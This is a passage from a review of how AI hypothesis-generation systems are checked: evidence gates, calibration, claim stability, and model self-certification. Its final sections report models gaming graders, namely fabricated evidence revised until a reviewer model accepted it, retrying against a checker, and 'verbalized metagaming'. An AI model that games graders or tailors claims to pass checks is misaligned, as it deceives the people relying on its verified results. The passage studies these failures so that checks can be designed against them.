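In the batch of 200 with 20 true hypotheses, the interleukin-2 rates would give about 12 true passes and 15 false ones, so 56% of passes would be false. Huang and colleagues warn against treating validated hypotheses as true discoveries. They suggest applying a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to e-values but did not test this. Under that procedure, for 25 of 200 hypotheses to pass at a 10% false discovery rate, each of the 25 would need an e-value of at least 80, which is higher than ZAP70's 30.78.

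Nine biologists and bioinformaticians each tested two interleukin-2 hypotheses for comparison with POPPER. POPPER's error rate and power were similar to theirs, and it finished 9.7 times faster and ran 2.5 times as many statistical tests. The speed difference is convincing, but the accuracy comparison is weak because there were only nine true and nine false hypotheses, so one different answer would change the error rate or the power by 11 percentage points. Two participants also described themselves as beginners at analysing genetic data.

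The team then used OpenAI's o1 model to classify 128 failed runs, and people checked 30 of its labels. The most common problem was misinterpreting a p-value (35.9% of failures), followed by ineffective tests (28.1%), tests that broke the implication assumption (17.2%) and incorrect code (8.6%). Only one run contained invented information, and none showed signs of p-hacking (manipulating an analysis to get a small p-value). Most of these errors therefore concern what a number means, so checking whether the number exists wouldn't catch them.

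Stoffl and colleagues point out that POPPER doesn't analyse statistical power, a gap that VERITAS addresses. POPPER instructs its summarising model to answer "False" whenever the tests fail to reject the null hypothesis. A study too small to detect an effect and a good study that finds none therefore produce the same answer.

### Whether the claim survives another analysis

A claim can have a small p-value and a narrow interval and still depend on which software processed the data. *A Scientific Claim Stability Framework for Evaluating MRI Morphometry Pipelines* (Can, Tran and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 10,370 brain scans. In this framework, a program writes claims from templates, without a language model. A claim might link the sizes of certain brain regions to a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease. The regions with the strongest statistics form the claim's support set.

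The team compared groups of claims after changing the dataset, the software, the map of brain regions or the type of measurement. Of 89 comparisons, they classified 41 as stable, 13 as moderately stable and 24 as fragile, and 11 lacked enough information. Only 13 were both stable and still predictive in the new setting.

The most striking results came from FreeSurfer and FastSurfer, two programs that measured brain volumes from the same scans. In eight comparisons, the two programs put the regional statistics in nearly the same order, with a median rank correlation of 0.903. But the median overlap between support sets $A$ and $B$ was only 0.098, where

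$$\text{overlap}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The effect also kept its direction in only about 55% of the supporting regions, and all eight comparisons counted as fragile.

The same shift in every region's score could explain why the order stayed the same while the conclusions changed. Suppose four regions score 5, 3, 1 and −1 with the first program, and 1, −1, −3 and −5 with the second. The order is the same, but the two regions with the strongest effects under the first program have the weakest under the second, and two effects change direction.

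Can and colleagues' further analyses fit this explanation but don't establish it. In scans with complete scanner information, adjusting for the scanner's magnetic field strength and the study cohort raised the overlap from 0.194 to 0.510, and every direction stayed the same in the median comparison. Much of the apparent disagreement between the programs therefore depended on a missing adjustment. Because agreement between the raw measurements isn't enough, an auditor should ask for the results under several reasonable pipelines and the adjustments used in each.

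### Whether models' probabilities match outcomes

Some systems attach a probability to a hypothesis, as the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol does with its beliefs. Such probabilities are *calibrated* if, for example, about 70% of the hypotheses given a 70% probability turn out to be true. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tests calibration with a benchmark called EDB-Bio, which contains about 96,000 hypotheses on how drugs affect genes in cancer cells, which genes those cells need to survive, and which genetic variants are associated with human traits. A model sees up to 16 results from related experiments and states the probability that a hidden experiment supports the hypothesis.

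The main measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $\theta_i$, which is 1 if the experiment supports the hypothesis and 0 if not:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-\theta_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. Half of the hypotheses in EDB-Bio are true, so always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. Neither Claude Opus 5 nor GPT-5.6-Sol did significantly better than that. However, Claude Opus 5 gave a true hypothesis a higher probability than a false one about 75% of the time, and GPT-5.6-Sol did so about 74% of the time. Their probabilities were useful for deciding which hypotheses to look at first, but not for measuring how likely each one was to be true.

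The benchmark's high share of true hypotheses may be part of the problem. The models' probabilities were too low on average, but might have been more accurate in a batch where only 20 of 200 hypotheses were true. Telling the models to start from 50% modestly improved their calibration but made their rankings worse.

Igoe and colleagues also measured whether models update by the right amount, using a method that doesn't depend on the models' starting probabilities. They compared the change in a model's log-odds after each new result with the change that the outcomes justified. A slope of 1 means that the updates are the right size, and a lower slope means that they are too large. Every model's slope was below 1, and the lowest was 0.13, for an untrained Qwen3 model that answered without reasoning first. When that model raised the odds on a hypothesis tenfold, the outcomes justified raising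 them by only about 35%.

A fixed formula is safer than asking a language model how much a result should count. In POPPER, Huang and colleagues tried replacing the e-value formula with a model's own estimates of how probable the data were under each hypothesis. The error rate rose to 15% on DiscoveryBench and 18% for interferon-gamma, above the permitted 10%.

Training helped considerably. Igoe and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3, called Ibis0, with rewards for accurate probabilities. The best version had a Brier score of 0.177 and ranked a true hypothesis above a false one 82% of the time. It still overreacted to evidence, with a slope of 0.41, and gave too much weight to the evidence presented first. Another version had a slope of 0.89 but a worse Brier score, so a good overall score doesn't guarantee that a model weighs each piece of evidence correctly.

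The improvement also carried over only partly to new areas. When the team trained a model on two of the three areas and tested it on the third, the model kept between 26% and 70% of the improvement in Brier score. Its probabilities were still on roughly the right scale, but it was much worse at ranking the hypotheses. The scale may have carried over because all three areas had the same 50% share of true hypotheses. A laboratory would need to check the calibration again on its own hypotheses, using outcomes the model had not seen.

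Calibrated probabilities can also help to choose the next experiment. Igoe and colleagues used Ibis0 to estimate which result would reduce uncertainty most, and its first choice yielded about 2.5 times as much information as the best choice by a frontier model. However, they measured information by the change in Ibis0's beliefs, which favours a method that uses Ibis0 to choose. The advantage over Claude Opus 5 was slight when measured by the probability assigned to the correct answer.

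## Setting evidence gates and testing whether they can fail

A system can attach good statistics to a claim and still put a bad claim forward if no rule or person acts on those statistics. An evidence gate is a rule that stops any claim that doesn't meet a requirement, such as an interval that excludes zero in two separate experiments. Somebody has to choose that requirement, and to test it they have to count how many bad claims it lets through and how many good ones it stops.

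### What decides, and what a failure triggers

| What decides | Example | If the claim fails |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed program | Is every cited identifier in the prompt? | The software rejects the answer and asks the model again |
| A heuristic threshold | Does each group in a pooled analysis have at least 17 entries? | The claim stays exploratory |
| A model's judgement | Does the evidence favour the hypothesis over its rivals? | The system lowers its confidence or runs more analyses |
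| A person | Is this plan sound enough to run? | The researcher changes or rejects the plan |

A fixed program works well when a question has one right answer, and two auditors who run it will get the same result. A heuristic threshold also runs as a program, but someone chose the cut-off, and claims just above and just below it differ very little. The threshold in the table comes from Brain Researcher, the platform for brain-imaging analysis. An agent pooled 21 published studies and concluded that activity in part of the prefrontal cortex differs between cultures when people think about others. Chen and colleagues report that the platform blocked the claim partly because each group contained only six to eight entries, and that the case ended with a design for a follow-up study.

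Some developers give language models no part in deciding whether a claim passes. dkNET's *LLM-PathwayCurator*, an entry in a directory of research resources, describes a tool that turns lists of biological pathways into claims backed by particular genes. A language model may propose claims, but the tool applies fixed rules to mark each one as pass, abstain or fail. The decisions are therefore reproducible, but they can still be wrong if the rules are bad.

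The consequence of a failed check matters as much as who decides whether it failed. Brain Researcher blocks an analysis that rescales its data before separating the training samples from the test samples, because this leaks information from the test samples into the model. The researcher has to fix the code and try again. A missing random seed brings only a warning, and the claim can go ahead with a caveat. Other failures lead to narrower wording, a hold until somebody replicates the claim, or review by a human expert.

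Evidence gates also need a policy for missing information. When a record lacks a field that a Brain Researcher review rule needs, the software skips the rule or issues a warning, depending on the rule. An agent that records less could therefore face fewer checks. Treating a missing field as a failure would be safer for the most serious errors.

Retrying is the riskiest response when the gate is unreliable, for the same reason that repeated analyses produce flukes. A model judge that wrongly passes 10% of bad claims would pass 34% of them at least once in four independent attempts. Retrying against a fixed program doesn't create false passes in this way, but it hides how often the first attempt failed.

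### A language model as the judge of evidence

Chen, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Stateful Discovery*, describe a system with a model-judged gate. StatefulDiscovery receives a dataset without a question and has to find something worth claiming within 40 code runs. For each pattern that it investigates, it writes a main hypothesis, some rival explanations, and checks for artefacts and robustness. After the analyses have run, a language model follows a set of instructions called the evidence judge:

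1. Check that sample sizes, filters and reported numbers match the code's output.
2. Check that the code did what the plan required.
3. Compare the main hypothesis with its rivals.
4. Mark each hypothesis as supported, weakened, refuted or inconclusive, and give a confidence from 0 to 1.

Any "red flag", such as a mismatch between the code and the record, caps the confidence at 0.6.

One dataset concerned whether hurricanes with more feminine names kill more people. StatefulDiscovery attributed the pattern to the 1960s, when storms had only female names and several were catastrophic. It would be hard to write a fixed rule that finds such an explanation in any dataset, which is the main argument for using a model here. But the model also decides what counts as a red flag, so the 0.6 cap has no effect on a problem that the model overlooks.

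Chen, Liu and Yang added the system's components one at a time and ran each version on the same 40 tasks. A separate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the final claims from 1 to 5 for evidential support and for value. Claims that scored at least 4 on both counted as high-quality.

| Version | Claims | High-quality | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adding the judge | 277 | 62 | 215 |
| With the judge | 142 | 38 | 104 |
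| With the judge and a component that chooses what to investigate next | 261 | 64 | 197 |

Adding the judge raised the share of high-quality claims from 22.4% to 26.8%, but their number fell by 39%, while the number of other claims fell by 52%. If the two versions had produced the same claims before judging, the gate would have removed 24 high-quality claims and 111 weaker ones. But the versions were run separately, so nobody can tell which claims the judge stopped.

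Two annotators also scored a sample of 120 claims, and their scores agreed reasonably well with Gemini's. This comparison tests Gemini, the outside scorer, but doesn't measure how often the evidence judge wrongly passes or blocks a claim.

The experiments also point to a problem with gates that test only for support. OpenEvolve, one of the systems in the comparison, had the highest average support, 4.78 out of 5, but 74 of its 351 claims merely described which data were available or what format they were in. Such claims pass a support gate easily because they have so little content. An auditor should check the content of the claims that pass as well as their number.

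A verdict also has to reach the later steps. In another test, Chen, Liu and Yang kept the judge's verdicts in the model's conversation but stopped saving them and the system's other findings as separate records. Average support fell from 3.76 to 3.11, and the number of high-quality claims fell from 64 to 24.

### A threshold is a policy until somebody measures its errors

Developers have to pick numbers such as the belief of 0.8 that the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol requires for "supported", or the score of 3 out of 5 that FirstResearch requires for falsifiability. These numbers express a policy about how much evidence is enough. They become evidence about a claim's quality only when somebody has measured two error rates:

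- **False passes:** the share of bad claims that get through.
- **False blocks:** the share of good claims that the gate stops.

A stricter threshold usually trades false passes for false blocks, and the best trade depends on what happens next. Suppose that a claim has probability $p$ of being good, that passing a bad claim costs $C_{\text{pass}}$, and that blocking a good one costs $C_{\text{block}}$. Passing the claim has the lower expected cost if

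$$p>\frac{C_{\text{pass}}}{C_{\text{pass}}+C_{\text{block}}}$$

If a bad ZAP70 claim would waste a $2,000 cell experiment and blocking a good one would lose a finding worth $18,000, the gate should pass claims that have at least a 10% probability of being true. Before publication the costs might be reversed, which would raise the threshold to 90%. A gate that suits choosing experiments may therefore be far too lenient for deciding what to publish, which is what Plato-Bio's publication gate has to do.

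Chen and colleagues measured the errors of Brain Researcher's review layer using 60 short descriptions of common analyses. Sixteen were invalid, 39 deserved a warning and five were sound. The layer classed none of the 16 invalid analyses as valid and blocked none of the five sound ones.

These samples are small. The developers estimate that even with no errors in 16 cases, the true false-pass rate could be as high as 19%. For the five sound analyses, an exact calculation gives an upper limit of about 45% on the false-block rate. Showing that the false-pass rate is below 5% takes roughly 60 invalid cases without an error, and showing that it is below 1% takes roughly 300.

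The definition of a false pass was also generous. The layer's decision differed from the expected answer in seven of the 60 cases, each time over whether to block or to warn. It may therefore have given some invalid analyses only a warning, which can let a claim through with a caveat. The developers also wrote the test cases after fixing the error in which an agent ignored the direction of an effect, and the cases came from the same source as the review rules. They describe the results as a check of internal consistency that does not indicate how often flawed claims escape review in real use.

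### The Cell Painting study

A study from Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States shows how a gate can produce good-looking scores without testing much. In *Auditing Retrieval-Augmented LLM Hypotheses for Longitudinal Cell Painting Morphology*, Park, Zhao and colleagues (July 2026) exposed human retinal cells to weak radiation for nine weeks, at five dose rates from 0.003 to 6.0 milligray per hour (a milligray is a unit of absorbed radiation). Each week they photographed the cells using Cell Painting, which stains several parts of the cell with fluorescent dyes.

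Software outlined the cells and measured nine features: area, perimeter, elongation, solidity (how few dents the outline has), brightness, and four texture properties. Each combination of week and dose had four treated wells, and each week usually had four untreated control wells. The team expressed each treated well's features as differences from that week's controls, in units of the typical spread between wells.

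For each of the 45 combinations of week and dose, a program assembled a prompt with three main kinds of evidence, and gave every item a fixed identifier:

- **The measurement:** one identifier per prompt, such as "obs_w4_d3.0" for week 4 at 3.0 milligray per hour, with the features that changed most.
- **Similar cells:** up to ten entries from JUMP, a public library of cells in which researchers had altered a gene or added a chemical.
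- **Literature:** up to ten passages found by searching for radiation and the cell line.

Gemini 3 Pro then wrote two to four hypotheses per prompt, 136 in total. Each had to cite the measurement and at least one other item, and to use one of 11 labels, such as "metabolic reprogramming" or "senescence-like" (senescent cells have permanently stopped dividing). In later passes, the model combined these hypotheses into phases and then into general claims that still included the identifiers.

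One general claim was that low dose rates cause a distinct adaptive state, with stress on the cell's protein-folding machinery and changes in metabolism, while higher dose rates cause enlarged, senescent cells. The model gave this claim high confidence.

### What V1's perfect score means

The first check, V1, passes a hypothesis $h$ only if all of its measurement identifiers $Q(h)$ and other identifiers $R(h)$ were in the prompt $p$, and neither set is empty:

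$$V1(h,p)=\mathbb{1}\big[Q(h)\subseteq O(p),\;R(h)\subseteq E(p),\;|Q(h)|>0,\;|R(h)|>0\big]$$

Here $O(p)$ and $E(p)$ are the identifiers that the prompt supplied. All 136 hypotheses passed, with 522 valid citations between them.

The V1 score was partly guaranteed because Park and colleagues applied V1 to answers that had already passed the same test. When an answer contained an invalid or missing identifier, the software rejected it and asked the model again, up to three times. None of the 45 prompts ran out of attempts, which is more informative, but this could have happened even if a fair number of answers failed at first. If 20% of attempts had failed independently, there would still have been a 93% chance of ending with 45 clean records. The number of rejected answers would better measure how often the model invents identifiers, but the paper doesn't report it.

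V1 is still a sensible gate for citation validity because it takes little effort to run and ensures that a reader can find every cited item. Citing the measurement was easy, since each prompt contained only one. The model could have picked its other citations at random from the prompt, and V1 would have passed them all. Park and colleagues state that V1 does not test whether a cited item supports the claim.

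### What V2 measures

The second check, V2, is supposed to test whether a label fits the cells. For each label, the team listed the features that should change, and in some cases the direction. They then scored each label by the share of the prompt's top features $T$ that appear on the label's list $P$:

$$\text{score}=\frac{|T\cap P|}{|T|}$$

V2 was a score calculated afterwards, with no threshold, so it did not stop any hypothesis. The paper gives one example in detail, a senescence hypothesis for week 4 at 3.0 milligray per hour:

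| Feature | Change | Expected in senescence |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | +2.145 | Either direction |
| Texture energy | −1.786 | Fall |
| Solidity | +1.364 | Either direction |
| Texture homogeneity | −1.204 | Not on the list |
| Area | +1.007 | Rise |
| Texture correlation | −0.756 | Either direction |
| Elongation | +0.621 | Either direction |
| Texture contrast | −0.268 | Rise |

Seven of the eight features are on the list, so the score is 7/8, or 0.875. Park and colleagues call this strong compatibility.

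The remaining calculations in this discussion of V2 are not in the paper, but they follow from its tables. Texture contrast fell instead of rising as listed, but it still counts as a match because the formula does not include direction. Requiring the right direction would lower the score to 6/8. The change in contrast is also small compared with the difference between a typical single control well and its own baseline, which is about 0.73.

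A bigger problem is that the senescence list contains eight of the nine features. Whatever happens to the cells, a prompt with eight features must include at least seven from the list, so the label cannot score below 7/8, or 0.875. A prompt with all nine always gives 8/9, or 0.889. The best scores in the study, at the two highest dose rates, were 0.875 and 0.889.

The opposite happens to labels with short lists. "Metabolic reprogramming" has only brightness and area, so it can never score above 2/8. The best score at the lowest dose rate was 0.236. Here is how several labels would score on the same eight measurements:

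| Label | Features on its list | Score by the formula | Score with directions enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senescence-like | 8 | 7/8 | 6/8 |
| Cell death | 5 | 4/8 | 2/8 |
| DNA damage response | 4 | 4/8 | 3/8 |
| Cell-cycle arrest | 4 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Oxidative stress | 3 | 3/8 | 2/8 |
| Metabolic reprogramming | 2 | 2/8 | 2/8 |

Park and colleagues say that V2 should penalise contradictions, such as a model predicting cell death when the cells have become much larger than the controls. Dying cells usually shrink, but "cell death" still scores 4/8 in this example, higher than "cell-cycle arrest", which does predict larger cells.

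Enforcing directions has a limited effect, because half the items on the senescence list can be met by a change in either direction. If every change in the example were reversed, so that the cells shrank and dimmed, "senescence-like" would still score 5/8.

List length appears to explain nearly all the scores in the study. Suppose that every prompt showed eight of the nine features, as the example does, and that the team averaged each label's score over nine weeks. Every average would then be a whole number of seventy-seconds, and all five of the best scores are:

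| Dose rate (milligray per hour) | Best score | As a fraction | List length that fits | List length ÷ 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.236 | 17/72 | 2 | 0.222 |
| 0.03 | 0.431 | 31/72 | 4 | 0.444 |
| 0.3 | 0.486 | 35/72 | 4 | 0.444 |
| 3.0 | 0.875 | 63/72 | 8 | 0.889 |
| 6.0 | 0.889 | 64/72 | 8 | 0.889 |

The last column is the average score a label would get if the missing feature were random. The same calculation works for all 14 combinations of dose and label in the study's general summaries. List length alone predicts an average score of 0.429, and the reported average is 0.434.

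If this reading is right, the cells can affect a label's score only by determining which one of the nine features is missing from the prompt. Counting the features in each released prompt would confirm or refute the assumption, but the limits on the senescence and two-feature labels hold whether a prompt shows eight features or nine.

Park and colleagues interpret the rise from 0.236 to 0.889 as a sign that V2 responds to the strength of the radiation. A simpler explanation is that the model chose labels with short lists at low dose rates and "senescence-like" at high ones. Those choices may have been reasonable, since the cells at high dose rates were generally larger, but V2 could not have shown that they were wrong. It also could not have given a good score to the claim about an adaptive state at low dose rates, because all three labels attached to that claim have two-feature lists.

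If V2 were used as a gate with a threshold of 0.65, it would pass every senescence hypothesis and block all others, whatever the cells looked like. The next longest feature list, for cell death, has five features and can score at most 5/8, or 0.625. With a threshold of 0.6, a cell-death hypothesis could also pass, but only if all five of its features were among the eight in the prompt.

### Comparing V2 with an outside measure

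Park and colleagues also compared V2 with a measure that doesn't involve a language model. They combined the features into 12 summary dimensions based on the control wells and calculated how far the treated cells had moved from the controls. Across the 45 combinations of week and dose, this distance had a correlation of 0.307 with a version of V2 weighted by the size of each change, so it accounts for only about 9% of the variation in that score. The 95% interval for the correlation, −0.001 to 0.566, just includes zero. The unweighted score had a slightly lower correlation, 0.282.

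The interval may also be too narrow. The 45 points come from five dose rates over nine weeks, so points from neighbouring weeks are probably not independent. Comparing whole dose rates gave a higher correlation, 0.661, but with only five points the interval ran from −0.363 to 1.

Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that the labels were right. If cells at high dose rates moved further from the controls, and the model tended to call those cells senescent, the score would rise with distance simply because the senescence list is long.

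Park and colleagues are careful about much of this. They call the comparison a sanity check because both quantities come from the same cell images, and they say the study has no known mechanisms to compare with and no expert judgements of support. They describe V2's lists as simplified and hand-written, and don't treat a high score as proof of a mechanism. But they don't mention list length or the missing check on direction, which are the reasons V2 couldn't serve even the modest purpose they gave it.

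### Testing a gate before relying on it

A developer can find such problems by feeding a gate claims that ought to fail. For V1 and V2, some of the results follow directly from the definitions:

| Planted fault | V1 | V2 |
|---|---|---|
| An invented identifier | Rejects the claim | Same score |
| A different item from the same prompt | Passes the claim | Same score |
| Every measured change reversed | Passes the claim | Same score |
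| Labels shuffled between claims | Passes the claims | About the same average |

V1 catches the fault it was built to catch, but V2 catches none of the faults, including the two it should catch. Shuffling is particularly useful because it needs no expert labels. If real and shuffled labels get similar scores, the score carries little information about fit. Simple first repairs to V2 would be to subtract the score expected from list length, enforce directions, and ignore changes no larger than those between control wells.

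Two further tests would examine the whole system. Eight of the nine weeks had four control wells, so the team could present two of them as irradiated and compare them with the other two. Any radiation mechanism the model proposed would then be false. The team could also keep the measurements but swap the dose rates attached to them. Each measurement's identifier contains the dose, and the literature is about radiation, so the model might write "senescence" at 6.0 milligray per hour from general knowledge. If the model's label changed with the stated dose rate even though the cell measurements were the same, the measurements would have contributed little to it.

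The false claims have to be plausible, or the gate may reject them too easily, as POPPER may have done with shuffled data. A developer also needs claims that ought to pass, such as a senescence hypothesis for cells treated with a drug known to cause senescence, because a gate that blocks every claim also lets no false ones through.

Some software has built-in stress tests. The PyPI page for the Python package *LLM-PathwayCurator* describes tests that alter the set of genes behind a claim to see whether the claim is stable, and tests that swap the study context to see whether the claim depends on it. Its *API reference* also lists stress settings called "dropout" and "contradictory". Such tests can expose fragile claims, but a claim can be stable and wrong, so they don't replace testing the software on claims already known to be true or false.

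Some screening methods can't reject everything, however poor the material. In *Knowledge Manifold Optimization for Scientific Discovery*, Obayashi, Kawagoe and colleagues (2026) place 99 papers on aerodynamics on a flat map and look for promising gaps between them. A program scores 441 points on the map by four measures, including novelty and support from nearby papers. It discards a point only if another is at least as good on all four and better on at least one, so at least one always survives. Nineteen points survive, and 16 remain after the team removes those with a novelty score of zero. A language model then writes up selected points as hypotheses.

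Choosing the points before the model writes anything prevents persuasive prose from influencing the choice. But even a map of meaningless text always has at least one point that no other point beats in this way, so only the rule about zero novelty could have emptied the list. To learn whether 16 is notable, the team could scramble the papers' positions and count how many points remain. Obayashi and colleagues also stress that a gap exists only relative to the papers on the map, so somebody may already have filled it elsewhere.

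Human gates need testing too. A person found the sign error that Brain Researcher's automated review had missed, but Chen and colleagues warn that a "reviewed" label could make people less careful. They did not measure this effect. A laboratory could do so by planting known errors in a few analyses, labelling only some of those analyses as reviewed, and comparing how many errors reviewers find with and without the label.

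## When the model that makes a claim also certifies it

Many evidence gates leave the decision to a language model, often the model that wrote the claim or a close relative of it. This self-certification takes several forms:

| Form | For the ZAP70 claim | What it easily misses |
|---|---|---|
| The model states its confidence | "90% likely to be true" | Whatever misled the model in the first place |
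| The model approves its own evidence | It certifies that run 0147 was a valid test | A flaw that it overlooked when it designed the run |
| A copy or sibling model reviews the claim | A second instance of the model reads the draft | A mistaken belief that both learned in training |
| Another model reviews the producer's record | A different developer's model reads the report and log | A failed run that the log leaves out |

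The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol combines the first two forms, since its agent both states a belief and certifies the evidence for it. All four forms can catch mistakes, but readers need to know how much passing should increase their confidence in a claim.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose a system writes 1,000 hypotheses, of which 200 are true. A checker passes 90% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones. That leaves 180 true and 240 false hypotheses, so one that passes has a 43% chance of being true, up from 20%.

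A second checker with the same error rates could be much more useful or almost useless, depending on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first:

| Checks passed | True hypotheses left | False hypotheses left | Chance of being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| First checker | 180 | 240 | 43% |
| First, then an independent checker | 162 | 72 | 69% |
| First, then a near copy | 180 | 216 | 45% |

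Of the hypotheses that the first checker passed, the near copy passes all the true ones and 90% of the false ones. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by the share of true hypotheses that pass, divided by the share of false ones that pass. A pass from the first checker multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.3 = 3. For the second checker, both shares have to come from hypotheses that already passed the first. A pass from an independent second checker triples the odds again, but a pass from the near copy multiplies them by only 1/0.9, or about 1.1. The near copy could still have the same 90% and 30% pass rates as the independent checker when each is tested alone on all 1,000 hypotheses, so readers can't distinguish the two from published accuracy figures.

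If each additional copy blocked a tenth of the remaining false hypotheses, it would take about ten copies to match one independent checker. In practice it would probably take more, because the false hypotheses that remain are the ones the copies are worst at recognising.

Real model reviewers can be weaker than the first checker in this example. For *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 1,099 research proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and removed the results. They labeled 641 proposals as sound and 458 as unsound from the conference reviewers' scores, leaving out papers with middling scores or much disagreement. Twelve language models then judged whether each proposed experiment could test its hypothesis. On average, they passed 91.8% of the sound proposals and 74.0% of the unsound ones. In a batch where 20% of proposals are sound, a pass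 at those rates would raise a proposal's chance of being sound only to 24%. A pass would be even weaker evidence that the hypothesis is true, because a sound proposal can still have a false hypothesis.

The team also told the models to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong. The models then passed only 19.9% of the unsound proposals, but also only 36.2% of the sound ones. At those rates, a pass would raise the chance that a proposal is sound to 31%. The instruction's effect varied widely between models. GPT-5.4 rejected everything, while Claude Opus 4.6 passed 66% of the sound proposals and 28% of the unsound ones, so a pass from it would raise the chance to 37%. Anyone who changes the model or its instructions therefore has to measure the error rates again.

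The conference reviewers had seen the results, so some "unsound" proposals may have had no visible flaw before the experiment. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the same text the models saw. The models still passed an average of 64.8% of those the researchers called unsound. Only one researcher judged each proposal, so some of these labels are probably wrong too. Newer models may do better, since GPT-5.4 with the ordinary instructions rejected 64.6% of the unsound proposals, far more than most of the others.

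### Why related models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. If a question has three wrong options and each model picks one at random, they will agree a third of the time. The paper reports substantially more agreement between models from the same developer or with the same architecture. Accurate models also agreed more on their errors, so a more accurate checker isn't necessarily more independent.

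Models may agree on a wrong answer because it is more tempting than other wrong answers, so their agreement doesn't prove that they learned the same mistake in training. The cause matters little to someone who wants a second opinion, because either way the second model may repeat the first one's mistake.

Models also tend to favour work like their own. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that model judges prefer text they generated themselves. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compares models checking their own solutions with models checking solutions from the same family or from other families. Models often favoured solutions that resembled their own reasoning, and extra training in reasoning could strengthen this preference. Self-checking brought little improvement on any task, while checking across families was often more useful.

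Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, offer an explanation. They measured how likely a model was to give each answer by itself, then showed it an answer from a tool, a user or another source. In simplified form, their rule for the odds of the proposed answer against a rival is

$$\text{final odds}=(\text{initial odds})^{w}\times k$$

where $k$ is the push from the new evidence and $w$ is the weight on the model's earlier view. An ideal reasoner has $w=1$. On arithmetic problems, nine models had weights between 0.20 and 0.65, so they gave their earlier views too little weight.

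One of their examples is a calculator that wrongly reports 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127. Suppose the checker initially considers 127 twice as likely as 137 and 100 times as likely as 138. With $w=0.5$ and $k=10$, if the calculator reports 137, the final odds are about 7 to 1 in favour of 137. If it reports 138 instead, the final odds for 138 are only even. An ideal reasoner would also find 137 easier to accept. A checker already inclined towards the producer's mistake is therefore easy to persuade, even if it weighs evidence normally.

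Checking a claim with a different developer's model helps but doesn't guarantee independence. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster, at grading work against a rubric. The two kinds agreed with each other more than with the human labels, and the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model. Disagreement among the human raters may explain part of this, because the models can agree with each other and differ from a label that is doubtful.

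Agreement between checkers is also a poor way to estimate their accuracy. Some statistical methods estimate accuracy from agreement without correct answers to compare with, but they typically assume that the checkers' errors are independent. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* points out that this assumption fails when models share errors, which is when an estimate is most needed.

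### Evidence that the model gathers and ignores

A model can properly approve its evidence only if it takes that evidence into account. Ríos-García and colleagues ran agents more than 25,000 times on scientific tasks and examined a sample of the logs. In one task, an agent had to identify metal ions in a solution by adding chemicals, testing flame colours and watching for solids to form. The agent had only a limited amount of the solution, so it had to choose tests that would distinguish between the possible ions.

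A language model labelled the steps in each log as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or commitments, then linked related steps. The team arrived at the 68% figure by counting a result with no link to any later reasoning as ignored evidence. In 53% of the logs, the agent stated a hypothesis without designing a test for it. It never updated a belief in 71%, and it used several independent lines of evidence to assess one hypothesis in only 7%.

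These are shares of all the sampled logs, including any in which no result contradicted the agent's hypothesis. Some tasks also needed little revision because the agent only had to follow a known procedure. Agents ignored evidence in 82% of the logs from such tasks and in 60% of those from tasks that required testing hypotheses. The 60% figure is more relevant to systems that write hypotheses.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the logs and was also one of the three models under study. To check its labels, people labelled 25 of the logs themselves. They agreed with the model 95.7% of the time and with each other 92.6% of the time. An expert had revised the model's instructions until its labels matched the expert's own reading, which probably raised the agreement. Even so, the comparison makes the labels more credible than a self-review that nobody had checked.

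A model can also judge an answer correctly and then fail to act on that judgement. Kawada and Kellis asked models in one trial whether a proposed answer was valid, and in another to solve the problem with the same answer in view. On a set of logic problems, models that had correctly rejected an answer still adopted it 93–100% of the time. A rejection recorded only as text in a model's conversation may therefore have no effect, so it is safer for a program to read the verdict and stop the claim.

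### Missing runs and claims written to please the checker

A model unrelated to the one that made a claim may share few of its errors, but it still can't review what the record leaves out. Suppose a system runs 20 analyses of ZAP70 and logs only the one that gave a significant result. A true claim and a false one that reached significance by chance can then have identical records. A reviewer that sees only the record has to give both the same verdict, so its approval doesn't help tell them apart, and neither does adding more reviewers of the same log.

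A pass is also weaker evidence when the producer can retry after a rejection. If the producer can submit each hypothesis to the first checker in the example above up to five times, and the attempts are independent, a pass raises the probability that the hypothesis is true from 20% to only 23%.

Feedback from the checker can improve a claim, for example by leading the producer to add a missing control, but it can also show the producer which wording the checker will accept. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *The Facade of Truth* that fabricated evidence, revised until a reviewer model accepted it, raised models' belief scores for false claims by an average of 93%. The final verdict doesn't show whether the producer fixed the experiment or only its description, so the record should include every rejected version.

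Training can have a similar effect on a larger scale. A model rewarded according to another model's grades may learn what the grader rewards as well as what makes an answer good. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model considers how it will be graded in its written reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6 Astra's successor seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is a commentator's impression, not a measurement, but it is a good reason to keep the final checker out of both training and revision.

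### Judging which research is worth doing

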